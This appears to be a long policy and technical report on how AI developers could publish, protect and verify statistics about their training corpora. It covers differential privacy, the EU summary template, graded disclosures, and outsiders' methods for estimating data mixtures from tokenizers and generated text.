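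Coarse figures are easier to explain than noisy ones, as supporters of the order argue. But accurate totals can be used to reconstruct individual records, so an agency that stops adding noise has to publish fewer totals or accept more risk of exposing those records. The *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), a joint protest by the Population Association of America and four other organisations, predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both.

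The effects on data have already begun. In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its largest household survey. It plans to publish trial tables for the 2030 census in mid-2027. The last census whose voting-district tables had no noise or swapping was in 1980. According to Jarosz and colleagues, those tables had less detail on race, did not count people of voting age, and gave figures for single blocks in only some areas.

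## How could agencies' methods be applied to a training corpus?

A developer could publish tables about its corpus much as agencies publish tables about people and companies. It would first have to decide whom the tables should protect. A census form is confidential, but most pretraining text is already on the public web. The confidential facts may be whether the developer used a text, how much of it, on what terms, and how a classifier labelled it. No developer seems to have applied formal disclosure control to a pretraining corpus, so the corpus figures in the examples are invented. The closest existing uses of such control are in summaries of Wikipedia's readership and of conversations with chatbots.

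### Choosing what to protect

| Who needs protection | What a table could reveal | What should count as one record |
|---|---|---|
| A person named in documents | That pages about them concern crime or illness | All documents that name the person |
| An author | That a classifier flagged their writing | All documents by the author |
| A licensed publisher | How much text it supplied | All documents from the publisher |
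| The developer | The mixture itself | No single record fits |

Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, so the definition of a record determines who is protected. Suppose a developer treats each document as a record and sets ε to 1. An attacker who starts with even odds can be at most 73% certain that a particular document is in the corpus. But privacy losses for documents by the same author add up, so the attacker can be up to 99.3% certain that an author's five posts are in the corpus. Treating each website as a record would protect the author if all five posts are on one site, but not a news agency whose articles appear on hundreds of sites.

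The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, faced this choice when it added countries to its daily counts of page views. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) explains that the foundation wanted to protect each reader but deliberately keeps no identifier that links a reader's visits. For older data, it therefore protected a fixed number of daily page views, 300 until February 2017 and 30 after that. The earlier number is higher because the logs then counted every preview of an edit as a view. With ε = 1, the average size of Laplace noise would be 300 views for the early data and 30 for the later data.

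For new data, each reader's device marks the first ten different pages viewed that day, and the foundation counts only those views, so one reader can change at most ten counts, by one each. Its daily privacy loss of ρ = 0.015 requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of √(10 / (2 × 0.015)), or about 18 views. The foundation publishes only noisy counts of 90 or more. The rounded version of the same data includes only counts above 1,000, according to *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025). The foundation could publish much smaller counts by adding noise because one reader can change so little.

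### Toxicity by language and source

One publisher can change a corpus table far more than one reader can change Wikipedia's counts. Suppose a developer releases the number of toxic and non-toxic documents for each language and source. Each document falls into only one cell, so a single ε of 1 covers the whole table. The largest publisher in the corpus may supply up to a million documents.

| | English web pages | News in a small language |
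|---|---|---|
| Documents | 5 billion | 200,000 |
| Flagged as toxic | 100 million (2%) | 4,000 (2%) |
| Average noise, if a record is one document | 1 | 1 |
| Average noise, if a record is one publisher | 1 million | 1 million |

If each record is a single document, the noise is negligible in both columns. If each record is a publisher, the published rate for English would typically be between 1.98% and 2.02%, but in the small language the noise would be about 250 times the number of toxic documents, and the published number would be negative about half the time.

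A cell would need 10 million toxic documents to keep the average error in its toxic count below 10%. If 2% of documents are toxic, that means 500 million documents in total, and very few languages other than English are likely to have that many. Noise that protects the largest publishers would therefore barely change the figures for English but would remove most small languages from the table.

The developer could copy Wikimedia's solution and count at most 1,000 documents from each publisher, which cuts the average noise to 1,000. If half of the small language's documents remain and 2,000 of those are toxic, the published rate might be 1% or 3%. But the table would no longer describe the training text. If one publisher supplied 100,000 of the 200,000 documents, the cap would exclude nearly all of its text from the count, although the model learns from all of it.

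Counting tokens causes a similar problem even when each document is a record. The Pile contains an encyclopedia of 28 million tokens, so the noise would need a scale of 28 million unless the developer also capped document length.

Differential privacy also leaves facts about groups visible. Adeleye and colleagues warn that page views by country can reveal a language minority's activity and expose its members to persecution. The foundation withheld data for some countries for this reason. A corpus table that gives a high toxicity rate for a minority's dialect could also harm its speakers, especially if the classifier misjudges that dialect.

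### Summaries in words

A developer might also describe a corpus in words, for example by having a language model name its main topics. A topic name can reveal a record if it describes a single dispute or patient. *Clio* (2024) addresses this problem for conversations with AI assistants. It uses an AI assistant to remove personal details and applies strict minimum group sizes, much like an agency's minimum cell count.

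*Urania* (2025) points out that such methods give no formal privacy guarantee. Its method groups similar conversations with a differentially private algorithm and describes the groups with keywords that occur in several conversations. Both methods should also work on documents, but the developer would have to remove copies before counting. Otherwise, a press release on 500 websites would easily pass a minimum group size even though one company wrote it.

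### A cell with one dominant publisher

The p% rule, which agencies use for business tables, suits licensed text. Suppose three publishers supply a developer with 2,100, 240 and 60 million tokens of Danish news, and the developer publishes the total of 2,400 million. The second publisher can subtract its 240 million and estimate the largest contribution at 2,160 million, which is only 2.9% too high. If the press has reported the largest publisher's licence fee, the second publisher can also estimate the price per token. With p = 10, the total fails the rule because the remaining 60 million tokens are less than 10% of 2,100 million.

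The choice of record also affects whether a cell passes. Suppose the largest publisher's text comes from three websites with 700 million tokens each, and the developer treats each site as a contributor. The cell then passes, because subtracting the two largest sites leaves 1,000 million tokens and the rule requires only 70 million.

The developer could merge Danish with Swedish and Norwegian news. If this adds three publishers with 500, 400 and 300 million tokens, the total rises to 3,600 million, and the second-largest publisher's estimate of the largest contribution is 48% too high. The merged cell passes, but readers no longer learn how much Danish the model was trained on.

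### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers train new models regularly, and a reader can subtract one summary from the next. Suppose two successive versions have these figures for licensed German news:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the corpus | 1,000 billion | 1,500 billion |
| Share of licensed German news | 0.80% | 0.74% |
| Tokens of licensed German news | 8.0 billion | 11.1 billion |

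The share fell, but the amount rose by 3.1 billion tokens. If the developer announced one new German licence between the two versions, that difference is a good estimate of how much text the new publisher supplied. Both totals can pass the p% rule even when the difference between them comes from a single publisher. A developer would therefore have to check each summary against all its earlier ones, as agencies do with their tables. If it used differential privacy, the privacy loss for each publisher that remains in the corpus would also add up from version to version.

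Outsiders can already make some comparisons without any summary. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, estimated mixtures from tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, so the order of the merges depends on the training text. Suppose pair A occurs 10 times per page in English and 2 times in code, while pair B occurs 4 times in English and 12 times in code. If the tokenizer merged B before A, the share of English, s, must satisfy

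4s + 12(1 − s) ≥ 10s + 2(1 − s)

so English is at most 62.5% of the text. Thousands of merges give many such limits, and the method finds the mixture that fits them best. On tokenizers with known training text, its typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and a little over one point for five sources such as books and web pages.

By these estimates, 99% of the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was in English, and 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's was in other languages. Llama 3's tokenizer copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so Hayase and colleagues analysed only the 27,744 merges its developer added. They estimated that 48% of the text used to learn those merges was in languages other than English. A tokenizer's training text can differ from the model's pretraining corpus, so these figures are only indirect evidence about the corpora.

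### When the total is the secret

Disclosure control protects the individual records behind an aggregate, but developers often want to keep the aggregate itself secret. In a lawsuit against a Californian disclosure law, xAI argued that the sources, sizes and types of its datasets are trade secrets, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. In March 2026, a judge declined to suspend the law and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

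Differential privacy is the wrong tool for protecting such a secret, because it hides single records and no single record contains the secret. If each document is a record and ε = 1, a table for a corpus of five billion documents would still give the share of code almost exactly. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the comparable example of a cloud company whose business secret is its mix of server types.

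Lin and colleagues instead measure privacy by how likely an attacker is to guess the secret figure to within a chosen margin, and distortion by how far the released data differ from the real data. In the cases they analysed, sorting the figures into bands came close to the best possible trade-off between the two, usually within a factor of three, provided the bands were narrow compared with the range of possible values. They tested this on real datasets, but not on training corpora.

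Suppose a competitor thinks that code is equally likely to make up any share of a model's training corpus from 0% to 40%, and would benefit from knowing the share to within one percentage point. A guess would be that close 5% of the time. If the developer publishes a range 20 points wide, the chance rises to 10%, and if the range is 10 points wide, it rises to 20%.

Reporting a proportion as a band makes the model's behaviour harder to predict. A band from 20% to 30% code, for example, would not show whether the corpus was above or below the level past which the base models in Liu and colleagues' comparison did better at programming but worse on language tests.

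### Delayed release and secure access

A developer could also publish exact figures after a delay of, say, a year, when competitors have less use for them. Researchers could still study how corpora relate to behaviour, because they need data on many models and can include old ones. But users of a new model would get no warning from its statistics until the delay ended, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

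If researchers had secure access to the corpus, as they do to data in statistical agencies' research centres, they would get exact figures immediately. They could also run analyses that nobody had planned, such as counting how often a particular stereotype appears. Staff would have to check each result against earlier ones, so that nobody could work out confidential figures by subtracting one result from another. An independent body would be better placed than the developer to select the researchers, because the developer would otherwise be choosing its own examiners.

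### Proving a statistic without showing the corpus

A published statistic is of little use if the developer could have made it up. In *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023), Duddu, Das and colleagues proposed that developers prove a statistic about their training data to a regulator or customer without revealing the data. In one test, the statistic was the share of female patients in a set of hand X-rays. The verifier trained many small models on data with different shares of female patients, then trained a classifier to recognise the share from a model's parameters.

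This classifier made too many mistakes to rely on alone, so Duddu and colleagues added a cryptographic check for disputed cases. The developer splits each number into two random-looking parts and sends one part to each of two independent companies. With arithmetic modulo 100, for example, 7 could become 62 and 45. Neither company learns the number, but together they can compute the statistic and train the model. For a pretraining corpus, the classifier would require the verifier to train many large models, and the cryptographic check would make an already expensive training run far slower.

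Special hardware is much faster. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Laminator* (2024) used one to certify facts about a training set, such as its ratio of men to women. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended the idea to language models, roughly as follows:

1. A program in the protected area calculates the statistic and a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes if the data change.
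2. The processor signs a certificate that links the program, the hash and the statistic.
3. A second certificate links the same hash to the trained model.

A verifier who compares the two certificates can tell that the statistic describes the text used to train the model. Training programs usually read documents in random order, which would change an ordinary hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore turn each document into a large number and multiply the numbers, which gives the same result in any order. Each document's position in the dataset is part of its number, so swapping documents would still change the result.

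They tested the system on BookCorpus and GPT-2 (124 million parameters). With the dataset on disk, certifying a statistic raised the running time from 332 to 577 minutes, while certifying the training raised it from 401 to 425. With the dataset in protected memory, the extra time was negligible. The system does not protect against physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious gap if developers run it on their own machines. They leave training across many machines, which every large model needs, to future work.

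Zero-knowledge proofs, which depend on mathematics instead of trusted hardware, let a developer prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of fine-tuning for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves a link between the finished model and a dataset that an authority has approved, without proving every step.

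A less demanding approach is to record the training run and check samples of it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) relies on models temporarily fitting recently seen text too closely, which leaves a trace of what they trained on. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), that method cannot reliably detect undeclared extra data. Liu and Sharma's system records a code for each batch of text and for the model before and after each step, then repeats a random 1% of the steps to see whether the results match. It added at most 19% to the training time of models with up to about two billion parameters.

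If each training step has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 63% for 100 false steps, 99.3% for 500, and 1% for a single one. Liu and Sharma found near-certain detection of harmful amounts of hidden data, but they spread the data evenly over the run. A developer who hid it all in one step would have a much better chance of escaping detection. Their certificate covers which texts the model saw, so a developer would still need to prove any statistic calculated from those texts.

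None of these methods makes the statistic more accurate. A certificate can prove that a classifier flagged 2% of documents, but the true toxicity rate may be very different. Certificates that only give a limit, such as "less than 16% code", can also reveal more than a developer intends. If readers know that the share is between 0% and 32%, five well-chosen limits can narrow it to a range of one percentage point.

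### What a release could contain

A useful release would include the statistics with the best evidence of a link to model behaviour, reported as precisely as possible while still protecting anyone who needs it.

| Statistic | What it helps predict | Suggested form |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen in training, by source and stage | Loss and some test scores | Bands of 5 percentage points |
| Tokens in each language | Skill in that language | Two significant figures |
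| Toxicity rate, with the classifier's error rates | Toxicity of the base model | Exact where no publisher dominates |
| Stance scores on a fixed list of issues | Which positions the model favours most | One decimal place |
| Text about AI, by portrayal and stage | Choices in similar situations | Bands, with examples |
| Largest source's share, by language and topic | Dependence on one source | Exact for public websites |

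Breaking the figures down by stage matters because text can have a different effect late in training. Even a complete release of pretraining figures would leave much of the finished assistant's behaviour unexplained without similar figures for post-training.

Noise would weaken these predictions more if the developer set a higher limit on the number of documents counted from each publisher. Suppose 300,000 documents support nuclear power and 100,000 oppose it, which gives a stance score of 0.5. If the limit is 10,000 documents per publisher, and it removes few documents, noise of average size moves the score by at most 0.05. With a limit of a million, noise would make the score meaningless. The developer should also publish the size of the noise, so that analysts who compare many corpora can correct their regressions for it.

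Suppression does more selective damage, because it removes the cells that one source dominates. In a language such as Uyghur, where state media are a major source of web text, readers would want to know if one outlet supplied most of the text on a political subject, but the p% rule would hide that cell. Developers could avoid this by applying the rule only to publishers whose licences promise confidentiality and publishing exact figures for public websites. They would then have to keep licensed text in a separate table, or withhold the combined totals, so that nobody could work out a licensed publisher's contribution by subtraction.

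## What do developers publish, and can outsiders check it?

Developers that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data, but the summary need not include any of the shares or rates that help predict a model's behaviour. Outsiders can roughly estimate the mix of training data behind some base models from the text those models generate, but they cannot yet do this reliably for finished assistants. The developers of the best-known assistants also publish some of the vaguest summaries.

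### The EU's template

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train each general-purpose model. The duty has applied to new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A single form covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, so readers cannot tell which text was used at which stage.

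The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a 10,000-fold range), or more than 10 trillion. In Maynard's dataset of these summaries, six of 11 models were in the highest band and five in the middle one. The developer also describes which languages the data cover, with a focus on the EU's official languages, but need not give any amounts.

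The requirements for sources depend on where the data came from.

| Type of data | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
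| Websites the developer crawled | Crawler names, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| User data | Which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all public data of the same type, such as text. Smaller datasets can matter too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents that made up only about 1% of the training text sharply reduced misaligned choices.

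The list of domain names could be the most informative part of the form. Wettig and colleagues counted more than 14 million sites in their sample of web text, so a list of the top 10% would have more than 1.4 million names. Readers could search it for government-controlled news outlets, for example. Small and medium-sized firms only have to list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

However, developers do not have to state how much text came from each site, so readers could not calculate how concentrated the sources are. The list also leaves out sites crawled by third parties, so a developer that takes its web text from Common Crawl only has to name Common Crawl, which supplies about three quarters of the tokens in a corpus like Dolma.

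The European Commission says developers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition of data sources", citing the protection of trade secrets. It requires the least detail about licensed data because the rights holders already know what they licensed. That reasoning applies to rights holders but not to other readers, such as a company that wants to know how diverse the data are before it builds on the model. The Commission lists this kind of check among the summary's purposes.

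In January 2025, the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, proposed a more detailed draft, under which developers would state the total size of their licensed, third-party and crawled data separately. Readers could then have calculated the rough share of each. The digital-policy group Open Future complains in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that the final version accepts broad ranges instead of precise figures on size and composition.

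Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular works were in the training data. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which cites the news outlet Euractiv, the AI Office is investigating compliance. No fine seems to have been announced.

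### What the published summaries are like

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. In January 2026 it found only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early August it had found 39. Its list has since grown to 80, of which it has graded 64. It also names 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none.

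In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), an assessor scores up to 242 checks as 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights each by importance. A second person verifies the scores. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade reflects whether people can find and understand it. The table shows some of the results.

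| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

Projects that publish their training data received most of the highest grades, while most leading developers received between C+ and D+. But a summary can get a high grade without revealing much about the corpus. Bria AI, which makes image generators, received a B+ and an A+ for its Bria 3.2 model, which it trained entirely on licensed data. The form requires very little information about such data. The assessors also count optional fields, so a low grade does not prove a violation.

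The 46 models without a summary include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The lab describes this list as preliminary. Some models may share a related model's summary, since one document can cover several models trained on the same data.

The AI Accountability Lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires this. Most developers that used Common Crawl did not state which version they used. New versions appear regularly, so without a date or version number, nobody can look up which pages were available to the developer.

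### Two summaries compared

The lab's grades for GPT-6 Astra are typical of a leading developer, and its grades for Apertus 1.5 are among the best. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5.

| Subject | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
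|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage" and many others | 1,782 combinations of language and script, in proportion to their frequency on the web |
| Large public text datasets | Common Crawl, with no version | Six, with links and descriptions |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent and research repositories | None named |
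| Removal of harmful text | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | A toxicity classifier trained on a named public dataset |

"Strong English coverage" could mean that 50% or 95% of the text is in English. OpenAI's summary for an earlier model has the same weaknesses. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the summary's section on public datasets only 8% for usefulness, largely because the section names no dataset except Common Crawl.

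OpenAI gives more information about synthetic data in its summary, naming GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training text for GPT-6 Astra. This matters because of the risk of subliminal learning between closely related models. But OpenAI does not give the amount of synthetic text or explain how closely these models are related.

The Apertus summary also has gaps. The institute ticked "yes" for crawling and for synthetic data but left the follow-up fields blank. The summary gives no percentages for languages or sources and no toxicity rate. But here outsiders can download the datasets and count for themselves. To reproduce the final mixture exactly, they would also need the program that prepared the text for version 1.5, which the institute had not yet released when it published the summary.

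### California's law

Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training datasets. The description must include the datasets' sources, their purpose, the number of data points (a range is enough) and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI is challenging the law in court.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* shows that a description can follow the law's headings and still reveal little. The company estimates that its datasets contain 4 to 5 petabytes, mostly text. At roughly four bytes per token, that would be at least 1,000 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times the pretraining text of Olmo 3. The estimate therefore probably includes a lot of data that the company collected but did not train on, or voice recordings, which take up far more space than text.

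### What technical reports disclose

Developers also describe their training data in technical reports, which can be much more detailed than the legal summaries. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. All 41 had publicly available weights, and the developers of 14 had also released training code and substantial information about the data.

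Thirty-seven of the 41 projects met the criterion for the size of the training data, but only two met the criterion for its composition by language, and only three met the one for its composition by subject or type of text. The two that met the language criterion were among the 27 projects with open weights only rather than the 14 more open ones, although anyone can measure the languages in a public corpus such as that of Apertus. Most readers need a clear statement of what the data contains, even when they can access it.

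Newer models often had poorer documentation than older ones. In 24 comparisons between successive models from the same family, the total score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. The report on the first Llama model lists each data source and its share. Later Llama reports describe the sources only in general terms or give shares only for broad categories. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 for its first models to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

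A model failed a criterion if its documentation met only part of the requirement, so a model whose report gave some language shares could still score zero. A language model made the first assessment. Both researchers then checked every score, but the second checked the first researcher's records instead of starting afresh. Because the study covers only models with public weights, it probably overstates how much developers in general disclose.

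### Which predictive statistics are missing

The table compares the EU's form with the statistics that have some evidence of a link to model behaviour.

| Statistic | What the form requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens by source | One size band for all text, names of large public datasets | Shares, and how often each source was repeated |
| Tokens by language | A description of the languages | Any amounts |
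| Toxicity rate | A general description of how illegal content was removed | The rate, and the classifier's errors |
| Stance scores | Nothing | The scores |
| Text about AI | Nothing | Its amount, content and timing |
| Largest source for a language or topic | Names of the top crawled sites | The amount of text from each site |

The form therefore reveals the least about stance scores and text about AI, the statistics most closely linked to values. The Commission designed the form mainly to help people exercise legal rights such as copyright, and neither statistic helps much with that.

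Even perfect compliance would help only a little. With a complete list of domain names, researchers could download a sample from each site and measure its toxicity or political leaning, but they would still have to guess how much text the developer took from each site and what it filtered out. If they weighted every site equally, their average could be very misleading for a corpus with many small sites and a few huge ones.

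### Estimating the mixture from generated text

When a developer does not publish its mixture, outsiders can try to work it out from the model. As earlier experiments showed, text that a base model writes without a prompt roughly reflects the composition of its corpus. The method in *LLMSurgeon* uses this in three steps:

1. Researchers train a classifier on documents from known categories, such as code and web pages, with 5,000 from each. They then measure how often it confuses them. The entry C_ij in a table C is the average probability that the classifier gives to category j when the text really comes from category i.
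2. They have the model write many texts from neutral prompts, run the classifier on them, and average its probabilities for each category. This gives a list of averages, p.
3. They look for the shares π that best explain these averages, given the classifier's known confusions.

In symbols, the third step finds the π that minimises

‖Cᵀπ − p‖²

where no share can be negative and all shares must add up to 1. This extends the correction for toxicity classifiers to many categories. It works well when the categories are easy to tell apart. If the classifier gives "code" an average probability of 0.9 on real code and 0.2 on web text, an error of 0.01 in its average on the model's output changes the estimated share of code by 0.01 / (0.9 − 0.2), or only 1.4 percentage points.

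The same calculation is much less reliable for categories that resemble each other. Suppose the classifier gives "C++" an average probability of 0.55 on C++ code and 0.45 on code in C, a closely related language. An overall average of 0.50 then means that half the code is C++, but 0.51 means 60%, so an error of 0.01 in the average changes the estimate by 10 percentage points.

The researchers tested the method on eight models with published mixtures. They measured success by overlap, which is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares. If the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10% and the estimates are 50%, 35% and 15%, the differences add up to 20 points, so the overlap is 90%.

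| Categories | Model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 types of source | LLaMA 7B | 95.1% |
| | OLMo 1B | 94.5% |
| | LLaMA 65B | 94.3% |
| | Amber | 78.9% |
| 17 parts of The Pile | Pythia 12B | 66.0% |
| | Pythia 2.8B | 63.2% |
| | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 61.9% |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30.4% |

A high overlap is easy to reach for most of these corpora because they consist largely of web text. OLMo 1B's corpus is 81.1% web pages, so a guess of 100% web pages would already give an overlap of 81.1%. The correction also adds little with six categories. Without it, the overlap for OLMo 1B is 92.8%.

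Relative errors can be very large for small sources. The researchers fixed all their settings and then tested the method on Olmo 3, where the overlap was 86.4%. The estimate for web text was close, at 75.4% compared with a true share of 76.9%. But the method estimated code at 12.4% instead of 7.1%, and Wikipedia at 8.3% instead of 0.04%, about 200 times the true share.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models on mixtures with 5%, 10% and 20% toxic text, and the method estimated the shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates were in the right order, so the method might help decide which of several models to test first. But an error of two or three points is larger than the toxicity rate of many web corpora, and the toxic text came from a single collection, which probably made it easier to recognise.

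### What the method assumes

The method can only divide text among its listed categories. If a corpus contains something else, such as legal documents, the method assigns it to whichever categories look most similar. The researchers had to make a similar choice for the true mixture of Olmo 3. They listed 12.6% of it as books, although Ettinger and colleagues' description of the corpus has no large category for books. That 12.6% is probably the corpus's academic PDFs.

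The method also assumes that the code or prose a model writes resembles the reference text for that category, and that the model writes each category about as often as it appeared in training. Prompt wording can break the second assumption. For OLMo 1B, the overlap was 94.5% with neutral prompts but 22.7% when the model was prompted for explanations.

Post-training should cause an even bigger problem because it is meant to change what a model writes. If an assistant answers every prompt with a polite explanation, its outputs reveal little about how much code or fiction was in its pretraining data. The researchers tested base models and warn that heavy post-training may distort the estimates.

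### Estimating the mixture from the tokenizer

Post-training does not change the evidence a tokenizer provides. As the previous section explained, the order of a tokenizer's merges limits what its training text could have contained. For example, one comparison of merges might show that English made up at most 62.5% of the text, and another that it made up at least 50%. Thousands of comparisons together can narrow the range much further.

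Some limits contradict each other because researchers count the pairs in their own samples, not in the tokenizer's real training text. Hayase and colleagues therefore let the solution break any limit and look for the mixture with the smallest total violation. For mixtures of ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 percentage points with samples from the same web collection as the training text to about 1.7 points with samples from Wikipedia.

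The method produced several estimates that the developers had not published. Code made up about 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and about 58% for the tokenizer of the first two Claude models. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, at least 68 languages each made up 0.1% or more of the training text, including French at 2.9% and Hindi at 1.4%.

These figures describe the tokenizer's training text, which can differ greatly from the model's. For example, the developers of the first Llama model reported that 82% of its pretraining data came from Common Crawl and C4 and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated that its tokenizer's training text was 11% web text and 23% books. They suspect that the developers trained the tokenizer on a separate selection of text.

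Developers also reuse tokenizers. GPT-4 uses the same one as GPT-3.5, and Apertus's tokenizer builds on one from Mistral, so an analysis of its merges would mostly reveal what text Mistral had chosen. A developer can also keep its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

### Using estimates to check a summary

If a developer published the shares of different kinds of data in a base model's corpus, outsiders could detect a gross misstatement, such as a claim of 5% code for a corpus with 40%. They could not detect an error of five percentage points, since the estimate of Olmo 3's code share was wrong by about that much. Outsiders rarely have anything to check at present, because summaries like OpenAI's don't include shares.

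The argument for secrecy is also weaker when a developer releases a base model, because competitors can then estimate its broad data mixture, and publishing the shares as wide ranges would reveal little more. If a developer releases only a post-trained assistant and keeps its tokenizer private, the mixture is much better hidden, but outsiders have almost no way to verify what the developer publishes about it.

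The AI Office could check more than outsiders can, because the AI Act allows it to request documents from developers and evaluate their models. It could ask for access to a base model, or accept a certified statistic of the kind described in the previous section. But a developer can comply without stating any shares as long as the form does not require them. The Commission has said it will review the form if experience shows a need.
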